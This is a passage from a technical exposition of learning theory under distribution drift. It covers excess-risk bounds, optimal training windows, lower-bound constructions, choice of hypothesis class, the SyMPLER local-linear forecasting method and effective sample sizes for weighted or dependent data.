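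$$R_{T+1}(\hat h)-R_{T+1}(h^*) \le 2\,\mathfrak R_m(H) + \frac2m\sum_t\mathrm{disc}(P_t,P_{T+1}) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Every term has doubled because the chosen predictor may be worse than it looked and the best one may be better. Drift can cause both at once. Suppose predictor A had an average past risk of 0.20 and now has a risk of 0.25, while B had 0.21 and now has 0.16. Each risk has changed by only 0.05, but a learner with unlimited past data would choose A and have an excess risk of 0.09. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) obtains the same factor of 2 for the drift error alone. It also shows that discrepancy can greatly overestimate this error, for instance when noisier labels raise every predictor's risk equally and leave the best predictor unchanged.

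The complexity term need not be doubled. Since $h^*$ depends only on $P_{T+1}$ and not on the sample, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error in the $h^*$ bracket without any Rademacher complexity. This reduces $2\,\mathfrak R_m(H)$ to $\mathfrak R_m(H)$ and leaves the other terms as they are.

### A window under slow drift

Now assume that $\mathrm{disc}(P_t,P_{t+1}) \le \Delta$ at every step. The newest training example is one step away from the example to be predicted, and the oldest is $m$ steps away. By the triangle inequality, an example $s$ steps away has a discrepancy of at most $s\Delta$, so the average over the window is at most

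$$\frac1m\sum_{s=1}^{m}s\Delta = \frac{(m+1)\Delta}{2}.$$

Doubling this for the excess risk gives $(m+1)\Delta$. Mohri and Muñoz Medina state the same result, but their printed proof has two index errors. Its sum includes $m+1$ examples instead of $m$, and its limit for the $t$-th example is $(T+1-m)\Delta$ instead of $(T+1-t)\Delta$.

The excess risk of empirical risk minimisation on the window is therefore at most

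$$2\,\mathfrak R_m(H) + (m+1)\Delta + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Mohri and Muñoz Medina also integrate this over all values of $\delta$ to bound the probability of a mistake at step $T+1$, averaged over training samples. That probability exceeds the lowest risk in the class by at most $2\,\mathfrak R_m(H) + (m+1)\Delta + 2\sqrt{\pi/m}$.

### The best window

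For a class of VC dimension $d$, the Rademacher complexity is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/m}$. (A finer argument than Massart's lemma, known as chaining, removes the logarithm.) The confidence term also shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, so the whole bound has the form $A\sqrt{d/m} + (m+1)\Delta$ for some number $A$. With unit constants, meaning that we set $A = 1$ and drop the stray $\Delta$, the quantity to minimise is

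$$f(m) = \sqrt{\frac dm} + m\Delta.$$

Its derivative is $-\tfrac12\sqrt d\,m^{-3/2} + \Delta$, which is zero when $m^{3/2} = \sqrt d/(2\Delta)$. The best window and the error it gives are therefore

$$m = \left(\frac{d}{4\Delta^2}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad f(m) = 3m\Delta = 3\left(\tfrac12\right)^{2/3}(d\Delta)^{1/3} \approx 1.89\,(d\Delta)^{1/3}.$$

At the best window, the statistical term is exactly twice the drift term. Lengthening the window by 1% lowers the statistical term by about 0.5% and raises the drift term by 1%, so the two changes cancel only when the statistical term is twice as large.

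In the running example, with $d = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.0001$, the best window is about 630 examples and the error is about 0.19 with unit constants. The table compares this window with one that is much too short and one that is much too long.

| Window $m$ | Statistical term $\sqrt{d/m}$ | Drift term $m\Delta$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.010 | 0.326 |
| 630 | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.189 |
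| 5,000 | 0.045 | 0.500 | 0.545 |

The length of the stream, $T$, does not appear in the formula. It matters only while $T$ is below 630, when the learner should train on every example. After a million examples, the learner still does best to train on the last 630, and the sum is still 0.19. If it used the last 10,000 instead, the statistical term would fall to 0.03, but the sum would be 1.03. Such a bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it holds for any predictor, because excess risk can never be above 1.

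The curve is fairly flat near the minimum. Windows of 315 and 1,260 examples, half and twice the best length, both give an error of about 0.21. A learner that knows the drift rate only roughly therefore loses little. The constant $A$ matters more. If it were 4 instead of 1, the best window would be about 1,590 examples and the error 0.48.

The error floor falls only with slower drift or a simpler hypothesis class, and it falls slowly because of the cube root. Halving the error requires one eighth the drift rate and a window four times as long.

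### How much drift a learner can tolerate

Earlier research often asked the question the other way round: if the learner is to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best predictor in the class, how fast may the distribution change? Solving $\varepsilon = 1.89(d\Delta)^{1/3}$ for the drift rate gives

$$\Delta = \frac{4\varepsilon^3}{27d}.$$

The allowed drift rate scales with the cube of $\varepsilon$ because an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, and the risks may move by no more than about $\varepsilon$ over that many steps. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by $d/\varepsilon^2$ gives an allowed drift of about $\varepsilon^3/d$ per step. With $d = 10$ and unit constants, an excess risk of 0.1 requires a drift rate of at most about 0.000015 (roughly a seventh of the rate in the running example) and a window of 2,250 examples.

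Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, already bounded the error of learning a target set while the distribution of the inputs drifts. His upper bound falls like $d/t$ over the first $t$ examples, then settles at a level that depends on the drift rate. He also gave a drift rate slow enough to make learning possible when the joint distribution of inputs and labels drifts and no predictor need be perfect (the *agnostic* case).

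Barve and Long (1996), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, then came close to settling the agnostic case. They measured drift by total variation distance and proved that a learner can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best predictor if the drift rate is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^3/(d\ln(1/\varepsilon))$. They also proved that a rate of order $\varepsilon^3/d$ is the most that any learner can tolerate. Only the logarithm separated the two results. Long (1999), in *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment*, removed it, which gives an error of order $(d\Delta)^{1/3}$. (Mohri and Muñoz Medina print Long's condition as $d\varepsilon^3$, but $d$ belongs in the denominator, since a richer class tolerates less drift.)

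Mohri and Muñoz Medina kept this rate but replaced total variation distance with discrepancy, which is never larger under the zero-one loss and can be much smaller. Their guarantee therefore covers every stream that Long's covers, as well as streams whose distributions change greatly with little effect on any predictor's risk. It also applies to any bounded loss.

### Why no learner can do better

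No method can avoid a floor like the one of 0.19, and a small example shows why. The example is needed because the 0.19 comes from one bound on one method, which doesn't rule out a better method with no floor.

Suppose there are ten equally likely inputs and the class contains all $2^{10}$ ways of labelling them, so $d = 10$. At every input the label is a fair coin toss until 630 steps before the test. From then on, the probability of label 1 moves by 0.0001 per step, up or down, in a direction chosen at random for each input. Consecutive distributions differ by 0.0001, both in total variation distance and in discrepancy. By the time of the test, the probability of label 1 is 0.563 at some inputs and 0.437 at the others. The best predictor picks the likelier label at each input, and picking the wrong one increases the probability of error there by 0.126.

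The learner has about 63 useful examples of each input. Where the probability has been rising, it averaged about 0.53 over those examples, so the learner can expect 33.5 ones instead of the 31.5 that a fair coin would give. But chance alone typically shifts the count by about 4. Even a rule that weights later examples optimally will get the direction wrong at about 28% of the inputs, for an expected excess risk of about 0.035. A longer stream does not help, because examples from before the change are tosses of a fair coin and carry no information about the directions. As with the randomly turning line on the circle, for any given learner there is some fixed set of directions that gives an expected excess risk at least this large.

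The expected excess risk depends on the length of the change, meaning how many steps before the test it began. If it had begun only 100 steps before, the learner would choose wrongly almost half the time, but each wrong choice would add just 0.02 to the risk, so the expected excess risk would be about 0.01. If it had begun 2,000 steps before, each wrong choice would add much more, but the learner would hardly ever make one. The most harmful length grows in proportion to $(d/\Delta^2)^{1/3}$, like the best window, and for slow drift the resulting excess risk is about $0.35(d\Delta)^{1/3}$.

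Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift*, apply the same idea to a different task, estimating the current distribution over $k$ possible outcomes from one observation per step. They measure error by the total variation distance between the estimate and the true distribution. In their construction, all outcomes are equally likely until $r$ steps before the end. The outcomes are grouped in pairs, and over the last $r$ steps, probability in each pair either moves steadily from one outcome to the other or stays where it is. They use Assouad's lemma, a standard tool, to add up the learner's unavoidable mistakes over the pairs.

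Their result also covers patterns of drift other than a fixed limit per step. Let $\Delta_r$ be a limit on the distance between the current distribution and any of the last $r$. Provided that these limits are small enough and grow without abrupt jumps, the lowest error that any method can guarantee is, up to a constant factor,

$$\min_{1\le r\le T}\left[\sqrt{\frac kr} + \Delta_r\right].$$

Counting how often each outcome occurred in the best window is enough to achieve this order. For a fixed drift rate, $\Delta_r$ is at most $(r-1)\Delta$, and the minimum is of order $(k\Delta)^{1/3}$, which is the classification rate with $k$ in place of $d$.

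Mazzetto and Upfal connect the two problems by observing that estimating the distribution in total variation means estimating the probabilities of all subsets of the $k$ outcomes at once, and that these subsets form a class of VC dimension $k$. Their result is therefore a lower bound on uniform convergence, the largest error over the class. It does not by itself bound the excess risk of a single chosen predictor from below; the general result for that is Barve and Long's. Both lower bounds also hold when drift is measured by discrepancy, because a stream that changes by at most $\Delta$ per step in total variation also changes by at most $\Delta$ in discrepancy.

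### What "tight" means

A bound is tight in this literature if the upper and lower bounds match up to a constant factor, which can be large. For $k = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.0001$, Mazzetto and Upfal's construction has a total drift of 0.1 over the last 1,000 steps. Their proof guarantees an error of at least $0.1/(16e^2)$, or about 0.0008, while their upper bound for counting outcomes over the same steps is 0.15. Both bounds scale the same way with $k$ and $\Delta$, but they differ by a factor of more than 100.

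The lower bound also concerns the worst stream for each algorithm. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) states that, for any algorithm and any suitable limits $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_T$, the algorithm's expected error is at least of the stated order on some sequence of distributions within those limits. The sequence may depend on the algorithm. The theorem therefore rules out a better guarantee that holds for every permitted stream, but it does not rule out a much smaller error on a particular stream.

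In one of Mazzetto and Upfal's examples, a share $1-\Delta$ of the probability stays fixed and only the remaining $\Delta$ moves among the outcomes. The distribution can change by $\Delta$ at every step, so a learner given only the drift rate can guarantee an error no better than order $(k\Delta)^{1/3}$, which is 0.1 for $k = 10$, $\Delta = 0.0001$ and unit constants. But the changes never accumulate, so every past distribution is within $\Delta$ of the current one. A learner given this fact can use its whole history and reduce the error to order $\Delta$, although the statistical term needs about a billion examples to become that small.

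Intermediate cases give intermediate rates. If the distance from the current distribution grows with the square root of the elapsed time, so that $\Delta_r$ is about $\sqrt r\,\Delta$, the two terms balance at a window of about 31,600 and an error of order 0.02, again with unit constants. Crammer, Even-Dar and colleagues report in *Regret Minimization With Concept Drift* that Freund and Mansour showed that learners can improve on the general rate when the joint distribution changes at a constant rate.

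The constructions so far place all the drift just before the test, but Mazzetto and Upfal show that the worst case can recur throughout a stream. They divide the stream into blocks, each of which starts from equal probabilities, drifts away in unknown directions and returns. The learner cannot use observations from one block to infer the directions in the next. For drift rates below $1/k$, the average error over an arbitrarily long stream of this kind is of order $(k\Delta)^{1/3}$.

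The cube root also depends on allowing labels that are close to coin tosses, as in the ten-input example. In *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) exclude such labels. They assume that at each step some predictor in the class gives the correct label, and that noise flips each label with probability at most $\eta$, for a fixed $\eta$ below 0.5. The best achievable excess risk then falls to order $\sqrt{d\Delta}$, up to logarithms, which is the same order as without noise. In the running example, with constants set to 1, this is 0.03 instead of 0.19.

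However, these rates don't account for computing time, and finding the predictor with the lowest empirical risk can take exponential time. For linear classifiers whose inputs all lie at least $\gamma$ from the boundary, Ma and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm with a risk of at most $\eta$ plus a term of order $\Delta^{1/3}/\gamma$, again up to logarithms. They also prove, assuming a standard computational hardness conjecture, that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on the $\Delta^{1/3}$ dependence, even if noise flips every label with the same probability.

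## Working out the complexity term and choosing the size of the class

The calculations so far apply to a fixed hypothesis class, with only the window left to choose. A learner can usually choose the class as well, and under drift the two choices depend on each other. A richer class needs more examples, so the window must extend further back to include older ones.

### Three effects of a richer class

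Enlarging the class raises the statistical error and lowers the approximation error. It can also raise the discrepancy, because the discrepancy is a maximum over all predictors in the class. The drug example shows all three effects. The drug works at doses between 30 and 70 milligrams. Doses were spread evenly between 0 and 60 milligrams and are now spread evenly between 50 and 100.

| Class | VC dimension | Discrepancy between old and new doses | Approximation error at new doses |
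|---|---|---|---|
| "Failure at every dose" alone | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Thresholds | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Intervals | 2 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Every possible labelling | infinite | 0.83 | 0 |

Going from thresholds to intervals removes the approximation error and leaves the discrepancy unchanged. Expanding the class to every possible labelling raises the discrepancy to 0.83 with no benefit. This value equals the total variation distance, which is the largest the discrepancy can be.

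Drift depends on the class partly because of how it is measured. Brock and Nagler directly compare the best predictor for the past with the best predictor for the next step, under conditions that need to hold only near those two predictors. Their measure takes no maximum over the class, so adding predictors that nobody would choose does not increase it. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026) likewise splits the risk so that the drift error depends only on the distributions and on the weights given to past examples.

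### Clean labels

How fast the statistical error grows with $d$ depends on the noise in the labels. Take the realisable case without drift, in which some predictor in the class is always right. A predictor with risk $\varepsilon$ gets all $m$ training examples right with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 1{,}000$ this probability is about 0.00004, so the predictor will almost certainly make at least one error on the sample, which rules it out. Hoeffding's inequality has $\varepsilon^2$ in the exponent instead of $\varepsilon$, and for the same numbers it gives 0.82 before its factor of 2. Combining the sharper inequality with the earlier count of labellings gives a statistical error of order $d\ln(m/d)/m$, or $d/m$ without the logarithm.

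Drift complicates this argument because earlier targets labelled the older examples, so there may be no predictor in the class that fits the whole window. Helmbold and Long show that the saving still holds. The current target disagrees with the label of an example $s$ steps old with probability at most $s\Delta$, so its expected number of errors on the window is at most about $m^2\Delta/2$. The predictor with the fewest errors makes no more errors than the current target. Once the number of examples is of order $(d/\varepsilon)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, a predictor with risk above $\varepsilon$ is unlikely to have an error rate of $\varepsilon/2$ or less on them.

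With unit constants and no logarithm, the quantity to minimise is now $d/m + m\Delta$. Its minimum is at

$$m = \sqrt{\frac d\Delta}, \qquad \text{where the error is } 2\sqrt{d\Delta}.$$

In the running example, the best window is 316 examples and the error is about 0.06, compared with 630 examples and 0.19 in the agnostic case. The current target makes about five errors on the 316-example window. The logarithm matters here, because keeping it in the statistical term increases the best window to about 550 examples and doubles the error to 0.13.

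Helmbold and Long's method tolerates a drift rate $\Delta$ of up to a constant times $\varepsilon^2/(d\ln(1/\varepsilon))$. Long later removed the logarithm, which makes an error of order $\sqrt{d\Delta}$ achievable. According to Hanneke and colleagues, Long did this by modifying the one-inclusion graph strategy, which predicts each label from a graph of the labellings the class allows instead of committing to one predictor.

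The matching lower bound comes from an example with ten water trucks. Each drives slowly along its own dusty road and is either spraying or empty, with equal probability. The learner has to say whether a randomly picked point is wet. Points ahead of a truck are dry. Behind a truck, the learner knows the answer only if an earlier example fell behind that truck. Together the trucks pass a share $\Delta = 0.0001$ of all points per step, so after 316 steps they have passed 3.2%. By then an average of only half an example has fallen behind each truck, and the chance that none has is about 61%. If none has, the learner has to guess whether points behind that truck are wet, so its overall probability of a mistake is at least $0.5 \times 0.61 \times 0.032$, or about 0.01.

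The wet stretches form a class of VC dimension 10. The same calculation for other values gives about $0.3\sqrt{d\Delta}$. Helmbold and Long embed this class in linear classifiers and in axis-aligned boxes, so the bound also applies to those classes.

The error of methods that run in polynomial time can grow faster than $\sqrt d$ as the class gets richer. Helmbold and Long's efficient method for linear classifiers tolerates a drift rate of order $\varepsilon^2/d^2$, up to a logarithmic factor. Its error is therefore of order $d\sqrt\Delta$, or 0.1 in the running example, and doubles when $d$ doubles. For linear classifiers through the origin, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, Hanneke and colleagues found an efficient method whose error is roughly of order $\sqrt{d\Delta}$.

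### Noisy labels and the Bernstein condition

Real labels are usually noisy, but noise alone does not force the slow agnostic rate. Suppose a predictor $h$ disagrees with the best predictor, $h^*$, on a share $V$ of inputs. Only those inputs help tell the two apart. If $h$ has an excess risk of $\varepsilon$, it makes $m\varepsilon$ more errors than $h^*$ on average over $m$ examples, but chance shifts this difference by about $\sqrt{mV}$. The learner therefore needs about $V/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

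With clean labels, $h$ is wrong wherever it disagrees with $h^*$, so $V = \varepsilon$ and about $1/\varepsilon$ examples are enough. With labels close to coin tosses, $V$ can be near 1 while $\varepsilon$ is tiny, and the learner needs $1/\varepsilon^2$. A *Bernstein condition* covers the range between these cases by assuming that, for every $h$ in the class,

$$V \le B\,\varepsilon^{\beta}, \qquad 0 \le \beta \le 1,$$

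for some constant $B$. The statistical error is then of order $(d/m)^{1/(2-\beta)}$. Balancing it against $m\Delta$ gives a total error of order

$$(d\Delta)^{1/(3-\beta)}.$$

The exponent is one third when $\beta = 0$, which requires no assumption, and one half when $\beta = 1$. In the running example, the resulting orders are 0.10 for $\beta = 0$, 0.06 for $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.03 for $\beta = 1$.

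The bounded noise that Ma and colleagues study satisfies the condition with $\beta = 1$. If noise flips each label with probability at most $\eta$, then choosing the wrong label at an input raises the probability of error there by at least $1-2\eta$, so $V \le \varepsilon/(1-2\eta)$. Their proof compares each predictor's losses with those of the current target on the same examples. Drift can distort this comparison by at most $2m\Delta$. The sampling error is of order $\sqrt{dV/m}$, plus a smaller term, and replacing $V$ by its limit leaves an inequality to solve for $\varepsilon$. The result, up to logarithms, is a window of order $\sqrt{d/(\Delta(1-2\eta))}$ and an excess risk of order

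$$\sqrt{\frac{d\Delta}{1-2\eta}}.$$

If noise flips up to 10% of labels, this is 0.035 in the running example, only slightly more than the 0.032 for clean labels. At 45% it is 0.10, the same as the general agnostic rate. The two rates are equal when $(1-2\eta)^3 = d\Delta$, and Ma and colleagues prove that their rate is optimal when $(1-2\eta)^3$ is above $d\Delta$. So faster drift or a richer class shrinks the range of noise levels at which the low-noise rate helps. The learner must also assume a value for $\eta$, because the condition concerns the unknown distribution.

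### What doubling the VC dimension costs

In the agnostic case, doubling $d$ multiplies the statistical error by $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41) without drift and the total error by $2^{1/3}$ (about 1.26) with drift. In the realisable case, the factors are 2 without drift and about 1.41 with it.

The factors are lower under drift because the learner can use a longer window. In the running example, going from $d = 10$ to $d = 20$ lengthens the best agnostic window from 630 to 794 examples. This offsets part of the rise in the statistical term but brings in more drift. If the learner kept the window at 630, the statistical term would rise by the full factor of 1.41.

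Although the richer class increases the error by a smaller factor under drift, the absolute increase is larger. With unit constants, the agnostic error rises by 0.049 under drift, from 0.189 to 0.238. On 100,000 examples without drift, it rises by 0.004, from 0.010 to 0.014. The extra predictors must therefore lower the approximation error by about twelve times as much on the drifting stream to be worth including.

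### Choosing between two classes

Suppose class A has $d = 10$ and an approximation error of 0.15, and class B has $d = 100$ and an approximation error of 0.02. The table adds the approximation error to the agnostic bound at the best window, with all constants set to 1. The total limits how far the learned predictor's risk can exceed the lowest risk of any predictor.

| Stream | Class A | Class B |
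|---|---|---|
| 100,000 examples, no drift | 0.15 + 0.010 = 0.160 | 0.02 + 0.032 = 0.052 |
| $\Delta$ = 0.000001 | 0.15 + 0.041 = 0.191 | 0.02 + 0.088 = 0.108 |
| $\Delta$ = 0.0001 | 0.15 + 0.189 = 0.339 | 0.02 + 0.407 = 0.427 |

B has the lower total without drift and under very slow drift, but A has the lower total at the drift rate of the running example. The totals are equal at a drift rate of about 0.00002. B also needs a longer history, with a best window at $\Delta = 0.000001$ of about 29,000 examples, compared with 14,000 for A.

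The break-even point is sensitive to the constants. If the statistical term were four times as large, the totals would already be equal at a drift rate of 0.0000013, and B's lead at 0.000001 would shrink, with a total of 0.241 against A's 0.253. Low noise has the opposite effect. If both classes satisfied the Bernstein condition with $\beta = 1$, B would have the lower total up to a drift rate of about 0.00009. The comparison also assumes the same drift rate for both classes. If A's discrepancy grew more slowly than B's, A would do better than the table shows. The totals are upper bounds, so a lower total for A doesn't prove that A's predictor has the lower risk.

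Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, prove a bound with the same three parts for squared error. They measure drift by total variation distance, so only the window affects their drift term. In their worked example, the learner sees one observation per step of a noisy response to an input $x$ between 0 and 1. The average response is a straight line plus a wave of height $\gamma$, and the slope of the line changes by $\Delta$ at each step. A linear model misses the wave, which costs it about $\gamma^2$, but its statistical error is of order $1/m$. A *kernel class*, which contains smooth curves of many shapes, can fit the wave but has a statistical error of order $m^{-2/3}$. (Squared error satisfies a version of the Bernstein condition on such classes, so these rates don't require clean labels.)

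The best window length is of order $\Delta^{-1/2}$ for the linear model and $\Delta^{-3/5}$ for the kernel class. The kernel class has the smaller total when $\Delta$ is below the order of $\gamma^5$. For $\gamma = 0.1$ and unit constants, the total at $\Delta = 0.0001$ is 0.030 for the linear model and 0.049 for the kernel class. At $\Delta = 0.000001$, it is 0.012 for the linear model and 0.008 for the kernel class.

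The drift term in this example is very loose. With a window of 100 and $\Delta = 0.0001$, the average past slope differs from the current one by about 0.005, which adds at most 0.00003 to the squared error, while the drift term in the bound is 0.01. Capponi and colleagues prove that a term of this order is unavoidable in a bound that must hold for all streams whose past distributions lie within a given total variation distance of the current one. But a stream in which only a slope drifts is far from the worst of these, so the true crossover may be at a faster drift rate than $\gamma^5$.

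They also compared models of monthly returns for 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016. During the three recessions in that period, a linear model trained on the last 64 months beat a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on all past data in more than half of the industries. These two models differ in both class and window, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. The window mattered by itself in 1994, 1996 and 2003, when a forest trained on 64 months beat the forest trained on the full history in at least half of the industries. A procedure that chose class and window together reached an out-of-sample $R^2$ of 0.049, 14% better than the best fixed window.

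The choice of class can matter more than adapting to drift. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) compared classifiers that adapt to drift with classifiers that ignore it, and found that the type of classifier often had a larger effect than adaptation did.

### VC dimension, Rademacher complexity or covering numbers

So far $d$ has measured the richness of the class. It is the easiest measure to use, because it depends only on the definition of the class and stays the same however the data drift. For the same reason, a bound based on $d$ does not get smaller when the data are easy. Suppose the nine features of the running example all rise and fall together, so that every input lies on one straight line. The classifier then reduces to a threshold on that line, with either side labelled positive, and it can label $m$ points in only $2m$ ways. For $m = 1{,}000$, Massart's lemma bounds the Rademacher complexity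 by 0.12, whereas the bound through $d = 10$ is 0.33.

Rademacher complexity reflects this difference. A learner that doesn't know the distribution of the inputs can estimate the complexity from the window by finding the predictor that best fits a set of random signs. This is convenient under drift because the bound requires the complexity only for the examples in the window, not for the next one. However, *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* notes that computing the complexity is NP-hard for some classes, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected.

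Fast rates require a *local* Rademacher complexity, which measures only how well the near-optimal predictors can fit noise. Capponi and colleagues list its order for several classes in regression. For linear models with $d$ features, it is $d/m$. A kernel class can have infinitely many features, and therefore an infinite parameter count, but its local complexity depends on how quickly the importance of successive features falls. If the importance falls exponentially, the local complexity is only $\ln m/m$. With 1,000 examples and unit constants, that is about the same as for a linear model with seven features. If the importance falls only polynomially, the rate is slower, as with the $m^{-2/3}$ in their example.

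*Covering numbers* suit classes whose predictors output real numbers or lie close together. The covering number at scale $\varepsilon$ is the smallest number of predictors such that every predictor in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of one of them. If inputs are spread evenly over a line segment, ten well-placed thresholds are enough for every threshold to agree with one of them on at least 95% of inputs. The union bound then needs to apply to only ten predictors, though the approximation adds an error of up to 0.05. The chaining argument adds up such covers over finer and finer scales, which removes the logarithm from the VC bound.

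Covering numbers depend on a choice of scale and a distance between predictors, which usually depends on the inputs. In *Prediction, Learning, Uniform Convergence, and Scale-sensitive Dimensions*, Bartlett and Long (2023) bound the closely related packing numbers, which give the largest number of predictors that are all at least a given distance apart. Their bound uses the *fat-shattering function*, a version of the VC dimension for real-valued predictors that counts only points where the outputs can differ by a clear margin. This combinatorial quantity can therefore be used to bound covering numbers when the distribution is unknown.

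### Sizing local linear models

A VC bound can also set the size of a training set in a working system. *Locally Linear Continual Learning for Time Series based on VC-Theoretical Generalization Bounds* (Ferreira, Lima and colleagues, March 2026) presents SyMPLER, a forecasting method that keeps a collection of linear models, each trained in one region of the inputs, and predicts with the model whose region is nearest. When SyMPLER's average error exceeds that of a naive forecast that repeats the last value, it stores the new examples in a buffer. If the buffer fills before SyMPLER's average error drops back below the naive forecast's, SyMPLER trains a new linear model on the stored examples.

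The buffer should be short, so that a straight line fits the region it covers, but long enough to avoid overfitting. Ferreira and colleagues start from a VC bound for regression,

$$R(h) \le \frac{\hat R(h)}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{d\,(\ln(m/d)+1) + \ln(4/\delta)}{m},$$

which is infinite when $\rho \ge 1$. The formula already sets several constants to 1, following a textbook's advice for practical problems. They solve $\rho = 1$ for the smallest usable $m$ at $\delta = 0.01$, fit straight lines to the solutions and round up. For $n$ input variables, and so $d = n+1$, the buffer size is

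$$m = 2(n+1) + 10.$$

With nine inputs the formula gives 30 examples, while $\rho = 1$ at about 25. At 30 examples the bound is finite but weak, since it allows a risk 19 times the training error. Reducing that factor to 2 would take about 180 examples. The formula also contains no drift rate. It finds where the bound becomes finite, so sampling must be fast enough that little changes while the buffer fills.

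In a simulation of a swinging pendulum, SyMPLER learned to predict acceleration from the angle with 13 local models, whose slopes were close to the true tangents. Ferreira and colleagues then added up to 100 irrelevant inputs. With all 100, the formula requires a window of 214 examples instead of 14. At 200 measurements per second, 14 examples cover about 4% of a swing cycle and 214 cover nearly two thirds, so each model had to fit most of a cycle instead of a short stretch. The error rose, although the pendulum moved as before, because the class with more parameters needed a window too long for the changes in the data.

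SyMPLER was also used to forecast the hourly electricity load of a US utility from eight temperature series. Trained on 2006, it predicted 2007 with a root mean squared error of 21.1, using 291 local models. A single linear model had an error of 44.2, and the best competing online method had 28.9. XGBoost, a strong decision-tree method trained on all the data at once, did better, with 18.6. But XGBoost's error on the January data rose by 66% after it was trained on the rest of 2006, while SyMPLER's rose by 11%. These results support the method as a whole, but they do not test the buffer formula, because the comparison included no other buffer sizes.

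Most of these experiments involve virtual drift. In one with real drift, the length of the pendulum's rod changed during training. Old and new models then covered the same angles, so instead of the nearest model, Ferreira and colleagues selected the one with the smallest error on the latest example. The error jumped at first, then fell once SyMPLER had added enough new models.

The VC bound also assumes that examples are independent, but successive measurements are not. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on a safety margin, because VC bounds are usually pessimistic and they rounded the buffer size up. With nine inputs, the rounding makes up for the dependence only if 30 successive measurements carry as much information as 25 independent ones. Fast sampling keeps the distribution nearly constant while the buffer fills, but it makes this less likely because each measurement is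 more similar to the one before. With eight temperature inputs, the buffer holds 28 hourly readings, which cover little more than one day of weather.

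## Counting what weighted or dependent examples are worth

The statistical term in the bounds so far shrinks as the number of examples in the window grows, if the examples are independent and count equally. Hourly temperatures are not independent, and many learners give recent examples more weight. In both cases, the statistical term is as large as it would be for a smaller sample of independent, equally weighted examples.

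### Weights

A weighted learner chooses the predictor with the lowest weighted empirical risk,

$$\hat R_w(h) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\ell\big(h(x_t),y_t\big), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t = 1.$$

If the losses are independent and each has variance $v$, this average has variance $v\sum_t w_t^2$. A plain average of $n$ losses has variance $v/n$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*,

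$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_t w_t^2}.$$

For a uniform window, each of the $m$ weights is $1/m$, so their squares add up to $1/m$ and $n_{\text{eff}} = m$. Uneven weights can make $n_{\text{eff}}$ very small. If one example has half the total weight and 999 others share the rest equally, the thousand examples are worth about four equally weighted ones.

*Exponential forgetting* multiplies every old weight by a factor $\lambda$ at each step, so an example $s$ steps older than the newest has weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^s$ once the history is long. The squares add up to $(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, which gives

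$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

A factor of 0.99 gives about 199 examples, however long the stream. (After only the first 100 examples, the effective sample size is 92.)

The proof needs few changes when the examples are independent but weighted. Replacing example $t$ changes $\Phi$ by at most $w_t$, so McDiarmid's inequality gives a confidence term of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n_{\text{eff}})}$. The complexity term is of order $\sqrt{d/n_{\text{eff}}}$, and the drift term is the weighted average of the discrepancies.

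Under a constant drift rate, the drift term depends on the weighted average age of the examples. With $\lambda = 0.99$ this age is 100 steps, the same as for a uniform window of 199 examples. For every $\lambda$, the average age matches that of the uniform window with the same effective sample size, so exponential forgetting gives the same bound as that window. In the running example, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.9968, and with unit constants the error is again 0.19. The weights that minimise the bound fall linearly to zero over about 900 examples, but they only reduce the error to 0.18.

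### Keeping every k-th example

The effective sample size depends only on the weights. If a sensor stores every reading twice, 1,000 equally weighted records contain 500 distinct readings, but the effective sample size is still 1,000.

The *β-mixing coefficient* $\beta(k)$ measures how much a stream's future depends on its past across a gap of $k$ steps. For each step $t$, the past is everything up to step $t$ and the future is everything from step $t+k$ onwards. The coefficient is the largest total variation distance, over all $t$, between the joint distribution of past and future and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent but each kept its own distribution. A stream is *β-mixing* if $\beta(k)$ tends to zero as $k$ grows.

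For independent examples, $\beta(k) = 0$. If each day's weather repeats the previous day's with probability 0.9, then $\beta(k) = 0.8^k/2$, which is 0.4 for consecutive days and 0.05 for days ten apart. If one coin toss before the stream begins sets every label, $\beta(k)$ is 0.5 for every gap, so the stream never mixes.

The standard way to use mixing is *blocking*. In its simplest form, the learner keeps only every $k$-th example in the window, which leaves $n = \lfloor m/k \rfloor$ of them. The proof then replaces the kept examples one at a time with independent ones that have the same individual distributions. Each replacement changes the probability of any event by at most $\beta(k)$. After at most $n$ replacements, including the one that makes the test example independent of the training data, the proof for independent examples applies, with an added penalty of $n\beta(k)$.

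Hanneke and Yang combine this argument with drift. Let $\Delta_t$ limit the discrepancy between $P_{t-1}$ and $P_t$, and let $\hat h_t$ have the lowest empirical risk on the examples at steps $t-k, t-2k, \dots, t-nk$. Its probability of a mistake at step $t$ is then at most

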